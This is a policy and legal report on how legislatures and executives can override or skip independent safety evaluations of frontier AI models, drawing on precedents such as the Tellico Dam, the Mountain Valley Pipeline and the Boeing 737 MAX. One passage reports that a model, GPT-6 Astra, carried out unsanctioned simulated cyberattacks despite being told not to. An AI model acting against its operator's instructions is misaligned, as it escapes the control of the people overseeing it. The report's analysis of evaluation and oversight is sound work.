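# Whether legislatures or executives can bypass independent safety evaluation of AI

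## What does it mean to bypass an independent safety evaluation?

An independent safety evaluation is a test or audit of a product by a body that neither builds the product nor gains from its approval. Aircraft, reactors and medicines have gone through such checks for decades. In artificial intelligence the practice is recent and centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Several laws and bills identify these models by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An evaluator may test whether such a model can break into a company's network, help a novice make a pathogen, or act outside its operator's instructions.

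A bypass, or override, is any act by a legislature or an executive that lets an AI system proceed without an independent evaluator's finding, or against it. Such findings can delay a product that a company wants to sell or a government wants to use, and legislatures and executives often have legal means to let the product go ahead anyway.

### What independence requires

An evaluator that depends on fees from AI developers has a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

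An evaluator also needs access to more than the public version of a model, because that version does not show how the company trained the model or what the model does with its safeguards off. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, among other things. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, where level 1 is the best of current practice and level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good outside evaluation today relies partly on trusting the information the developer provides.

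Governments can also take away evaluators' access to models. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026 the British AI minister announced that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, had resumed tests of such models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

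According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Outsiders can rarely tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct only factual errors in a draft.

Protection from dismissal matters most for evaluators inside government. A minister who can remove the head of a testing body at will does not need to dispute its findings. Ministers can also change what the body looks for. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *The AI Security era has begun*, published in the newsletter Transformer, interpreted the change as a turn towards catastrophic risks, which may well have sharpened the institute's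 work. But although the institute is independent of the companies it tests, it is much less independent of ministers, who could narrow its remit again in a way that suits them better.

### Evaluator, certifier and decision-maker

An evaluator reports its findings, which bind nobody. When the British government published the AI Security Institute's first survey of frontier AI in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology explained in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the survey gave decision-makers data and made no policy recommendations.

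A certifier has a stronger position because the law forbids the sale or use of a product without certification, a formal finding that the product meets a safety standard. The European Union's version is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market.

The decision-maker is whoever lets the product go ahead: a minister, an agency head or, where the law is silent, the company's own management.

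In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June 2026 US executive order on voluntary testing lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set a classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, do the assessments and would leave the final decision to government agencies.

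An official can ignore an evaluator without breaking any law, but needs legal authority to bypass a certifier. If the official lacks that authority, a legislature would have to grant it.

### The forms of bypass

Suppose a law bars companies from releasing a frontier model until a national laboratory has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Officials could try to get a model released sooner in at least seven ways. The examples here are all invented.

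| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Repealing the duty | The legislature strikes the testing section from the law. |
| Exempting a class | An amendment takes every model built for the armed forces out of the law. |
| Waiving a case | The minister lets one company skip the test for one model because a foreign rival has just launched. |
| Deeming the test passed | A budget act declares that a named model "shall be treated as having met" the standard. |
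| Shortening the deadline | The laboratory gets ten days instead of ninety, after which the company may release. |
| Cutting the evaluator's budget | The legislature pays for six testers where it used to pay for sixty. |
| Replacing its head | The president dismisses the laboratory's director and appoints one who has promised quicker approvals. |

Lawyers have names for several ways of bypassing an evaluation. An exemption excludes a class of systems or users from the requirement from the start, while a waiver lets an official with legal authority lift the requirement in a particular case. A deeming clause is a provision in a statute that declares a requirement met or a fact true, whatever the evaluator found.

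A short deadline undermines an evaluation when it is combined with default approval, meaning permission that takes effect if the reviewer runs out of time. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in November 2026 that would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and would permit deployment if the government didn't finish in time. Under such a rule, cutting the evaluator's staff can allow a model to be deployed without a completed review.

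A bypass can become law through a rider, which is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, often a budget or defence bill that must pass. A sunset clause ends a power or an exemption on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, so Congress can remove a testing duty that a state imposed.

Budget cuts and new appointments don't change the legal duty. The laboratory still issues reports, and a company can still point to a completed test, so these forms of bypass are the hardest to spot from outside.

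Overriding a finding also differs from never asking for one. If the laboratory reports that a model gives real help with a pathogen and the legislature then deems the test passed, courts, journalists and the next government can still compare the official reasons with the laboratory's evidence. If the legislature exempts the model before anyone tests it, there is no such evidence, and after an accident nobody can show what officials knew. A waiver can override a finding or prevent one, depending on whether the official signs it after or before the results arrive. Skipping the test leaves less information, although overriding a finding is usually the more serious act politically.

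### Who tests frontier models, and who can stop a release

Of the four kinds of evaluator that test frontier models in late 2026, only the developers can stop a release. The other three are the US government's testing body, its British counterpart, and private organisations.

Developers hold the complete model before anyone else does, and they choose the launch date. OpenAI, for example, suspended the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports. But a developer gains from approval, and even its honest tests can miss what an outsider would look for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the earlier GPT-6 Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that in AISI's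 simulated attacks, run with the model's cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI was summarising many evaluations and AISI was examining one kind of failure, which customers who had seen only OpenAI's summary would have missed.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to AISI's summary, they concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. Moonshot had already released the model, so the assessment could inform users and governments but could not prevent the release. The June 2026 executive order does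 not create a veto over American models either, because its framework authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

AISI gets early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make those agreements compulsory. In August 2026 the AI minister said only that he would consider regulation to force testing if needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the promised AI bill had still not appeared by September. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a December 2026 release from 10 Downing Street, the prime minister warned of a dangerous tipping point, but the release still presents AISI's independent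 evaluation as an offer of support to the companies.

Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the security firm Irregular. They depend on contracts with developers, and the public rarely sees the terms. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it was able to conduct, which shows that OpenAI controlled that depth. Some proposals would give private evaluators official status by having a government license them as independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI developers. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill with the 30-day review, doubts that outside testers can replace a government review, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

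### What one evaluation produced

AISI's Zero Energy test shows what can be lost when officials skip an evaluation. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberate route to the target, and the NCSC's reviewers found no complete path through it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

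Each model started on a machine with a connection to the network and no login details. It had to recover the scrambled password, or hash, of the chief administrator account in the company's research division, and it received no hints on how to do so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give the results:

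| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

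AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The test therefore measured what an intruder who already had a foothold could do, and did not show whether either model could have gained one unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. OpenAI replied, in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since larger budgets or a human guiding the model could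 improve on them.

Without the test, the public would still have had some information, because OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. But a company's rating of its own product is open to doubt, since the company can gain by playing down a danger or by advertising a powerful model. When Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability in April 2026, sceptics argued that the company was exaggerating, according to the research group Epoch AI. AISI had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare models directly, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier 32-step attack simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

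CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom Zero Energy* reports that the behaviour AISI observed in the Zero Energy test supports OpenAI's "critical" rating. The test also measured the attack's cost and duration, and showed that AISI's own forecasts had been too slow. The NCSC then told British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers an earlier episode, describes the institute's role as surfacing potential risks before they reach the public. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of that month, and the findings came out on 1 December. No British law required OpenAI to wait for the findings before launching.

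## How can a legislature set aside a safety finding, and what limits it?

Even if a law required a company to wait for an evaluator's findings, the legislature that passed it could change it. The simplest way is an ordinary amendment, in which a member introduces a bill that removes or narrows the testing duty, the relevant committee examines it, both chambers vote and, in the United States, the president signs. This process is slow, and members must vote openly on the duty itself.

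A rider, which is a provision attached to a larger bill, is usually quicker and less conspicuous than separate legislation. Members who dislike it must either accept it or vote against the whole bill, which may fund several departments for a year. A president considering a veto faces the same choice. Congress attached a rider for Boeing's 737 MAX to a spending bill in December 2022.

### The Tellico Dam

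Congress used a rider to finish the Tellico Dam in Tennessee after an expert agency, the Supreme Court and a cabinet-level committee had all ruled against it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began the project in 1967 to provide electricity, control floods and develop a struggling area. In 1973 a zoologist, David Etnier, discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river. About four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to carry out projects that jeopardise an endangered species.

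The Interior Department listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975. It had found that the fish apparently lived only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood, and that flooding would completely destroy its habitat. The finding concerned wildlife rather than human safety, but it raised the same legal problem because an expert agency had concluded that a project would do something the law forbids.

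TVA assured the appropriations committees in Congress that the Act did not apply to a dam so near completion and that it was moving the fish to another river. The committees agreed, and Congress kept paying for the dam. When conservationists sued, TVA argued that these payments had repealed the Act as it applied to Tellico.

Six of the nine justices rejected that argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). They held that a legislature's intention to repeal a law must be "clear and manifest". Courts should be especially slow to find a repeal in a spending act, they said, because legislators who vote for money are entitled to assume that the agency will spend it lawfully. The money for Tellico came from a lump sum for TVA's whole budget, so a member who had not studied the committee papers would not have known of any conflict. The committees' opinions were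 not law, and House rules forbade changes to existing law in appropriation bills. Justice Lewis Powell dissented because he thought Congress could not have meant the Endangered Species Act to stop a dam that was practically finished.

Congress then created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of seven senior officials who could exempt a project if it had no reasonable alternative, its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives, and it served the public interest. Congress gave the panel 90 days to decide on Tellico. By then the director of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1978) had determined that completing the dam would make the snail darter extinct.

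The committee unanimously refused the exemption on 23 January 1979. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), its staff compared finishing the dam with partly removing it and developing the valley around a free-flowing river, and found the costs and benefits about equal. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, moved to refuse the exemption for that reason. On the same day, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on condition that the builders limit their water use and set up a $7.5 million trust fund for whooping crane habitat.

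Tellico's supporters went back to the appropriations process, this time with explicit wording. A senator and a congressman from Tennessee put an exemption into the annual energy and water bill, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*. The Senate accepted it on 10 September by 48 to 44. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species* (1979), the Carter administration opposed the exemption, but the president signed the bill.

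The rider is a single sentence attached to TVA's yearly payment in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-69* (1979). It "authorized and directed" TVA to complete and operate the dam notwithstanding the Endangered Species Act "or any other law". The justices had found no such clear instruction a year earlier. The House rule against changing the law in appropriation bills did not block the rider, since each chamber enforces its own rules and can waive them. The court order against the dam did not block it either, because an order about future conduct depends on the law continuing to forbid that conduct.

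TVA closed the floodgates in November 1979. According to EBSCO, the snail darter survived because it was relocated, and the government later reclassified it from endangered to threatened. The forecast of extinction was wrong, but Congress did not know that when it voted.

### Stopping the reviewer

Right below the Tellico sentence in the same act, Congress gave the Water Resources Council, a federal planning body, $34.6 million. It forbade the council to spend any of that money on reviewing proposals or plans for federal water projects unless a later statute authorised funds for the purpose. The council kept its other duties but could not pay anyone to do the reviews.

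A funding ban of this kind usually lasts only as long as the money it is attached to, so the U.S. Congress has to keep renewing it. It also helps a developer only if the law lets the project go ahead without a review. If the law forbids sale without certification, defunding the certifier keeps the product off the market, unless the law also provides for default approval. Appropriators can also protect a reviewer. In the same act, Congress reserved 731 posts for the office that regulated nuclear reactors.

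The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn an agency's rules. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, whose members then have a limited time to propose a resolution of disapproval. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. If the president signs the resolution, the rule has no effect, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a later statute specifically authorises it.

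The bar on reissuing a similar rule can remain in force after the Congress that voted for it has ended. The Act does not define how similar a new rule can be, and it largely keeps courts from deciding the question, so an agency that tries again takes a legal risk of unknown size. Congress first used the Act successfully in 2001, to overturn a federal standard on workplace injuries from repetitive or awkward movements. Two decades later, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not replaced the standard.

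The Act does not cover a duty that Congress has written into a statute, and its text does not cover a decision about a single product either. But Congress can interpret "rule" broadly. In 2025 it used the Act to cancel federal waivers for California's vehicle-emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the waivers were not rules. California challenged the cancellation in court.

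### Declaring the requirement met

The leading case on deeming clauses arose from lawsuits that environmental groups brought to stop logging that threatened the northern spotted owl in the old forests of Oregon and Washington. One federal court had blocked 163 timber sales.

Congress responded in the Interior Department's appropriations act for 1990. It ordered two agencies to sell set amounts of timber and banned logging in certain areas. It also declared that managing the forests according to those bans was "adequate consideration" for meeting the legal requirements at issue in the pending lawsuits, which it identified by name and docket number. The wording appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Soc*.

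The effect is clearest in the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, one of five statutes the groups relied on. Before the clause, a judge had to decide whether a timber sale would kill or take a spotted owl. Afterwards, an agency could comply either by sparing the owls or by keeping loggers out of the newly protected areas, even if owls died elsewhere. A judge could therefore decide the case without the biologists' evidence, although that evidence had not changed.

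An appeals court held that Congress had unconstitutionally dictated the result of two lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed because Congress had replaced the legal standard and left judges to apply the new one. The Court also held that an appropriations act could modify other laws in this way. Michael Blumm, a law professor, called the result "mostly puzzling and potentially unsettling" and described it as a blank check for riders in the subtitle of his *Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court*.

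That may go a little too far, because the timber clause expired after a year and still left courts to decide whether a particular sale broke the new bans. The justices also declined to decide whether Congress could make a change that applied only to the pending cases. A clause that deemed one named product safe without setting a new standard would be harder to defend on the reasoning in *Robertson*.

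### Ratifying permits: the Mountain Valley Pipeline

Congress can also approve an agency's decision after the fact, so that the decision stands whether or not the agency followed the law in making it. It did this for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile gas line from West Virginia to Virginia. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit had repeatedly cancelled the pipeline's permits because agencies had not complied with environmental statutes. By 2023 the federal land agencies were on their third round of approvals, according to a U.S. government brief (2023). That April, environmental groups challenged the Fish and Wildlife Service's latest assessment of the pipeline's effects on protected species.

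Congress intervened on 3 June 2023 through the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a law meant mainly to suspend the federal debt limit and avoid a default. Section 324 was a concession to Joe Manchin, a West Virginia senator, according to Howe on the Court's *Supreme Court rules in favor of Mountain Valley Pipeline* (2023). The section ratified every federal approval the Mountain Valley Pipeline needed and ordered agencies to keep those approvals in force. It also barred all courts from reviewing the approvals, including in lawsuits already under way. Only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit could hear challenges to section 324 itself.

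The Fourth Circuit nevertheless halted construction in July while it considered how much authority it still had. The Supreme Court lifted the halt on 27 July without giving reasons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress's Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2023) points out. The order therefore sets no precedent on whether section 324 is constitutional.

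Two weeks later, in *Appalachian Voices v. United States Department of the Interior* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit dismissed the lawsuits. The judges held that ratification had left them nothing to decide, because the environmental laws no longer governed these permits. They also held that Congress had in any case removed their power to hear the challenge. They did not rule on whether Congress was entitled to do so, because only the other court could now decide that. Judge Roger Gregory agreed with the outcome but called section 324 a blueprint for building a pipeline "by legislative fiat". Judge Stephanie Thacker answered politicians who blamed the court for the delay by offering a contrary view, that the company and the agencies could have finished by then if they had followed the law.

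At Tellico, the experts had found against the dam, and Congress had to order its completion in spite of them. The Fish and Wildlife Service had cleared the pipeline, however, and Congress prevented a check on whether that clearance was sound. A ratification clause therefore doesn't help a developer whose reviewer has refused. It also covers only what Congress approved. Lawyers for the pipeline company conceded that opponents could still challenge a new branch line, and the government's lawyers conceded that the court could hear a case if a pipe leaked or exploded.

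### How strong are the constitutional limits?

Opponents of such laws usually start from *United States v. Klein* (1872). During the Civil War, the federal government seized cotton from V. F. Wilson, a former Confederate soldier. A statute let owners recover the value of seized property if they could prove their loyalty, and Wilson had a presidential pardon, which the Supreme Court treated as conclusive proof of loyalty. After his estate won, Congress declared that a pardon was proof of disloyalty and told the courts to dismiss claims that relied on one. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it interfered with the president's power to pardon and the courts' power to decide cases.

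The justices have steadily narrowed *Klein*, which would invalidate section 324 and several similar laws if it meant that Congress may never determine the result of a pending case. They now explain the decision largely by the pardon involved, saying that Congress tried to dictate a result through a legal standard it had no power to set. Under that explanation, *Klein* gives little protection to a safety review, because Congress created the requirement and may change it.

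The most recent full test was *Patchak v. Zinke* in 2018. David Patchak, a landowner in Michigan, had sued the Interior Department for taking nearby land into trust for a tribe that wanted to build a casino. While his case was pending, Congress ratified the department's decision and ordered courts to dismiss any lawsuit relating to the land. Patchak lost, but a majority of the justices did not agree on the reasoning.

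In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for four justices that Congress may change the law but may not compel "findings or results under old law". For example, it could not pass a statute that reads "In Smith v. Jones, Smith wins." He thought that taking away the courts' power to hear a class of cases was a change in the law like any other. Chief Justice John Roberts, with two colleagues, replied that Congress had in effect written "In Patchak v. Zinke, Patchak loses". According to Verdict's *Supreme Court Divides Over What a Law Is* (2018), he reasoned that the deadline for new lawsuits had passed, so the law could affect only Patchak's.

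Justice Sonia Sotomayor shared the dissenters' doubts about laws that merely close the courts to one proceeding. But she and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted against Patchak on the separate ground that the government may withdraw its consent to being sued. The justices therefore split four to four on closing the courts in this way.

Roberts is more convincing about what Congress was doing, but Thomas's rule is easier to apply. Courts would struggle to say how many pending cases a law must affect before it stops being a disguised verdict, and Thomas observed that picking the winners in more cases would hardly make Congress's position stronger. The weakness of his rule is that a competent drafter can nearly always satisfy it. Congress may not enact "Smith wins," but it can probably enact a new standard that only Smith can meet.

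Ratifying an agency's action is legally safer than barring lawsuits over it. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in *Patchak* that he knew of no substantial argument against Congress ratifying what an agency had done, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit understood the three dissenters to agree. A cautious drafter would therefore rely mainly on a ratification or deeming clause and include the ban on lawsuits as a backup.

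Congress faces some firmer limits. It may not punish people for acts that were lawful when they did them, single out someone for punishment without a trial, or order courts to reopen final judgments. These limits protect litigants and defendants, but none of them protects an evaluator's finding.

### Single-subject rules in the states

Unlike the US Constitution, most state constitutions prohibit combining unrelated matters in one bill. Typically a bill may deal with only one subject, which its title must express, and courts can strike down a provision outside that subject. Under such a rule, a state legislature that wanted to drop a safety review would have to do so in a bill about safety review, where opponents would notice it.

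Courts tend to define "subject" broadly when they apply the single-subject rule, but they sometimes find violations. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the California Supreme Court held that lawmakers had broken the rule by changing scores of unrelated laws in one bill under the heading of fiscal affairs, though it applied the ruling only to later bills.

California and New York both have frontier AI laws, but California's single-subject rule covers statutes generally, while New York's covers only private and local bills. A separate New York clause keeps unrelated provisions out of the governor's appropriation bills. Neither state's rule restrains Congress, where some members have tried to preempt state AI laws.

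### Declaring a fact: the Safety of Rwanda Act

The British Parliament has gone further than the American examples, because it can declare a disputed fact true without presenting the declaration as a new legal standard. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, finding a real risk that Rwanda would return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. The government signed a new treaty with Rwanda, and in April 2024 Parliament passed the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act, which required officials and judges to treat Rwanda conclusively as a safe country. Courts could still consider whether Rwanda was unsafe for a particular person because of that person's circumstances, but they could not hear evidence that it was unsafe in general.

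Ministers argued that the treaty had dealt with the judges' concerns. It may have, but the Act prevented any court from weighing that claim on fresh evidence. Courts would still have been barred from doing so if Rwanda had broken its promises, because the declaration had no expiry date and no procedure for revising it.

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare one incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which embarrasses the government but leaves the Act in force. In this case the restraint was political, as the government that took office in July 2024 abandoned the scheme.

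### What would carry over to AI

These cases concern fish, owls, a casino, a pipeline and refugees, so applying them to a statute that requires AI evaluation is an inference, but their reasoning does not depend on the subject. If Congress required an independent evaluation before the release of a frontier model, it could very probably repeal the requirement, exempt a class of models, or declare a weaker check sufficient, and it could do any of these in a budget or defence bill. Companies that had invested in compliance and members of the public who relied on the tests would have little constitutional ground to object.

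*Hill* would still give the evaluation some protection against being overridden by accident or by evasion. If Congress paid the Defense Department to deploy a model that had not passed its tests, a court should hold that the testing duty still applied, because funding alone does not repeal a law. Congress would have to write the override into a bill, where opponents could at least find it and vote against it.

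Congress is less likely to pass a clause for one named AI model than a standing exemption or a default approval, which work without a new vote each time. The Tellico rider came eight months after the committee's refusal, when the dam was still there to exempt. AI development moves faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's tests, and a developer could replace a model before Congress finished a bill about it. General provisions are also the easiest to defend under *Patchak*, because they do not single out one company's lawsuit.

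A deeming clause would also become outdated, because a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards after approval, whereas a dam stays much the same. Unless Congress tied the clause to a particular version and configuration, a system that nobody had tested could legally count as "evaluated". And if Congress deemed the test passed but said nothing about lawsuits, people whom the model later harmed could probably still sue, just as the pipeline's owners would still have to answer for an explosion.

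## What happened when Congress overrode safety rules for aircraft, spacecraft, food and trucks?

The Tellico rider overrode a rule that protected a fish, but Congress has also set aside rules that protect people, including airline passengers, diet-soda drinkers, motorists and space tourists. Each time, it attached a time limit or other conditions, but the amount of safety review it left in place varied widely.

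### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor was wrong and the software kept pushing the nose down. According to Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck*, Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly enough to recover, and experts thought that a confusing series of cockpit alerts had made recovery harder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had exempted the MAX from some of its alerting rules after Boeing persuaded the agency that the older design was safe and that the MAX should stay as similar as possible to earlier 737s.

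Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern alerting system, which separates warnings from less urgent messages so pilots can decide which problem to deal with first. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified, but Boeing had two years to get the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 certified with the old system.

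By autumn 2022, Boeing was clearly going to miss the deadline. The FAA's head, Billy Nolen, told the Senate that the MAX 10 would not be ready before summer 2023, according to The Columbian. Without an extension, Boeing would have to redesign the cockpits or cancel both models, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, had already said it might cancel the MAX 10. The company said an extension would also be safer, because pilots who moved between MAX models would get the same alerts in each.

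Nolen's letter dealt with timing, but the FAA also criticized Boeing's engineering work. In October it told Boeing that the MAX 7 safety assessments did not record every assumption about what pilots would do in an emergency. Aviation Week explains that manufacturers may not rely on pilots to prevent the most catastrophic failures, and that a mistaken assumption about pilots had contributed to the crashes.

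Pilots disagreed about the extension, and some supported Boeing's argument. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents 15,000 American Airlines pilots, opposed the extension and rejected the claim that mixed cockpits would confuse its members. The president of the Southwest pilots' union told Aviación al Día (2022) that the whole 737 family should be certified "under the same rules". The Air Line Pilots Association took no public position, but its experts privately told lawmakers that granting more time was the less risky choice. The victims' families wanted the modern system, and 800 relatives and friends signed a letter accusing Calhoun of "resorting to bullying Congress".

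Senator Roger Wicker first tried to extend the deadline through the annual defence bill. Congress eventually put an exemption in the year-end spending act, which became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline. The text, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, keeps the alerting rule but provides that it "shall not apply" to any application submitted before 27 December 2020. Boeing had applied for both 737 MAX models by then. The change is an exemption because it covers every application submitted before a fixed date, although Fox Business' *Congress includes waiver for Boeing's new 737 MAX jets* called it a waiver.

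In exchange, Congress required the MAX cockpit to have a third source of angle-of-attack data, which makes a single faulty sensor easier to detect, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. One year after certifying the MAX 10, the FAA must stop approving newly built MAX aircraft that lack this equipment, and after three years nobody may fly a MAX without it. The second deadline covers MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft already in service, according to AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022). Boeing must pay, and the FAA must brief Congress every quarter.

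These conditions added less to Boeing's work than they might seem to. Boeing was already adding both features to the MAX 10, and many people had expected the rest of the fleet to get them too, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. But Congress turned a plan Boeing could have dropped into a legal duty with a deadline.

Congress changed the standard but left the FAA's own review in place. It did not declare either aircraft safe or tell the FAA when to approve it. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA still planned to evaluate the new equipment and certify it only "as appropriate".

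The review lasted almost four more years. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and alerts. The agency also made Boeing redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. If Congress had declared the MAX 7 safe in 2022, airlines might have flown it with that fault.

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that Boeing counted almost 1,000 test flights and that the aircraft had to meet the 2020 act's stricter requirements for safety assessments and human factors. The equipment deadlines are now October 2027 and October 2029.

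The long wait weakens part of the case for the exemption. Boeing had said a cockpit redesign would threaten the two models, yet they took until 2026 even without one. But a redesign would have needed its own tests, so it is unclear whether Boeing could have finished it in the same time.

### Saccharin

On 9 March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. The agency had little choice under the Delaney clause, a provision of federal food law that bars it from treating an additive as safe if the additive causes cancer in humans or animals. The clause does not let the FDA weigh the risk against the benefit to diabetics, or allow small doses because only large ones have caused harm.

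Saccharin made up 5% of the rats' diet. American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025) compares that with drinking 800 cans of diet soda a day, while Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984) puts the figure at about 1,000. Opponents of the ban thought that nothing could be learned about ordinary use from such doses.

Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin* defended the use of high doses in animal tests. Laboratories can afford only small groups of animals, so they use high doses to make a rare effect visible. If a dose gives cancer to 10 rats in 100 and the risk is proportional to the dose, a thousandth of that dose would give cancer to 10 rats in 100,000. No ordinary experiment could detect that rate, but among 220 million people it would mean 22,000 cases. This calculation assumes that the risk stays proportional at low doses, so it fails if saccharin causes cancer only above some threshold.

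Congress sided with the public, which was angry about the ban. For 18 months, the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) barred the health secretary, whose department included the FDA, from taking certain actions to restrict saccharin. It also ordered research on saccharin and on how the government should regulate cancer-causing substances in food. In the meantime, foods containing saccharin had to carry a cancer warning. President Carter signed the act without comment, according to a news report quoted in Reason's *Saccharin Saga*. Congress later renewed the moratorium several times.

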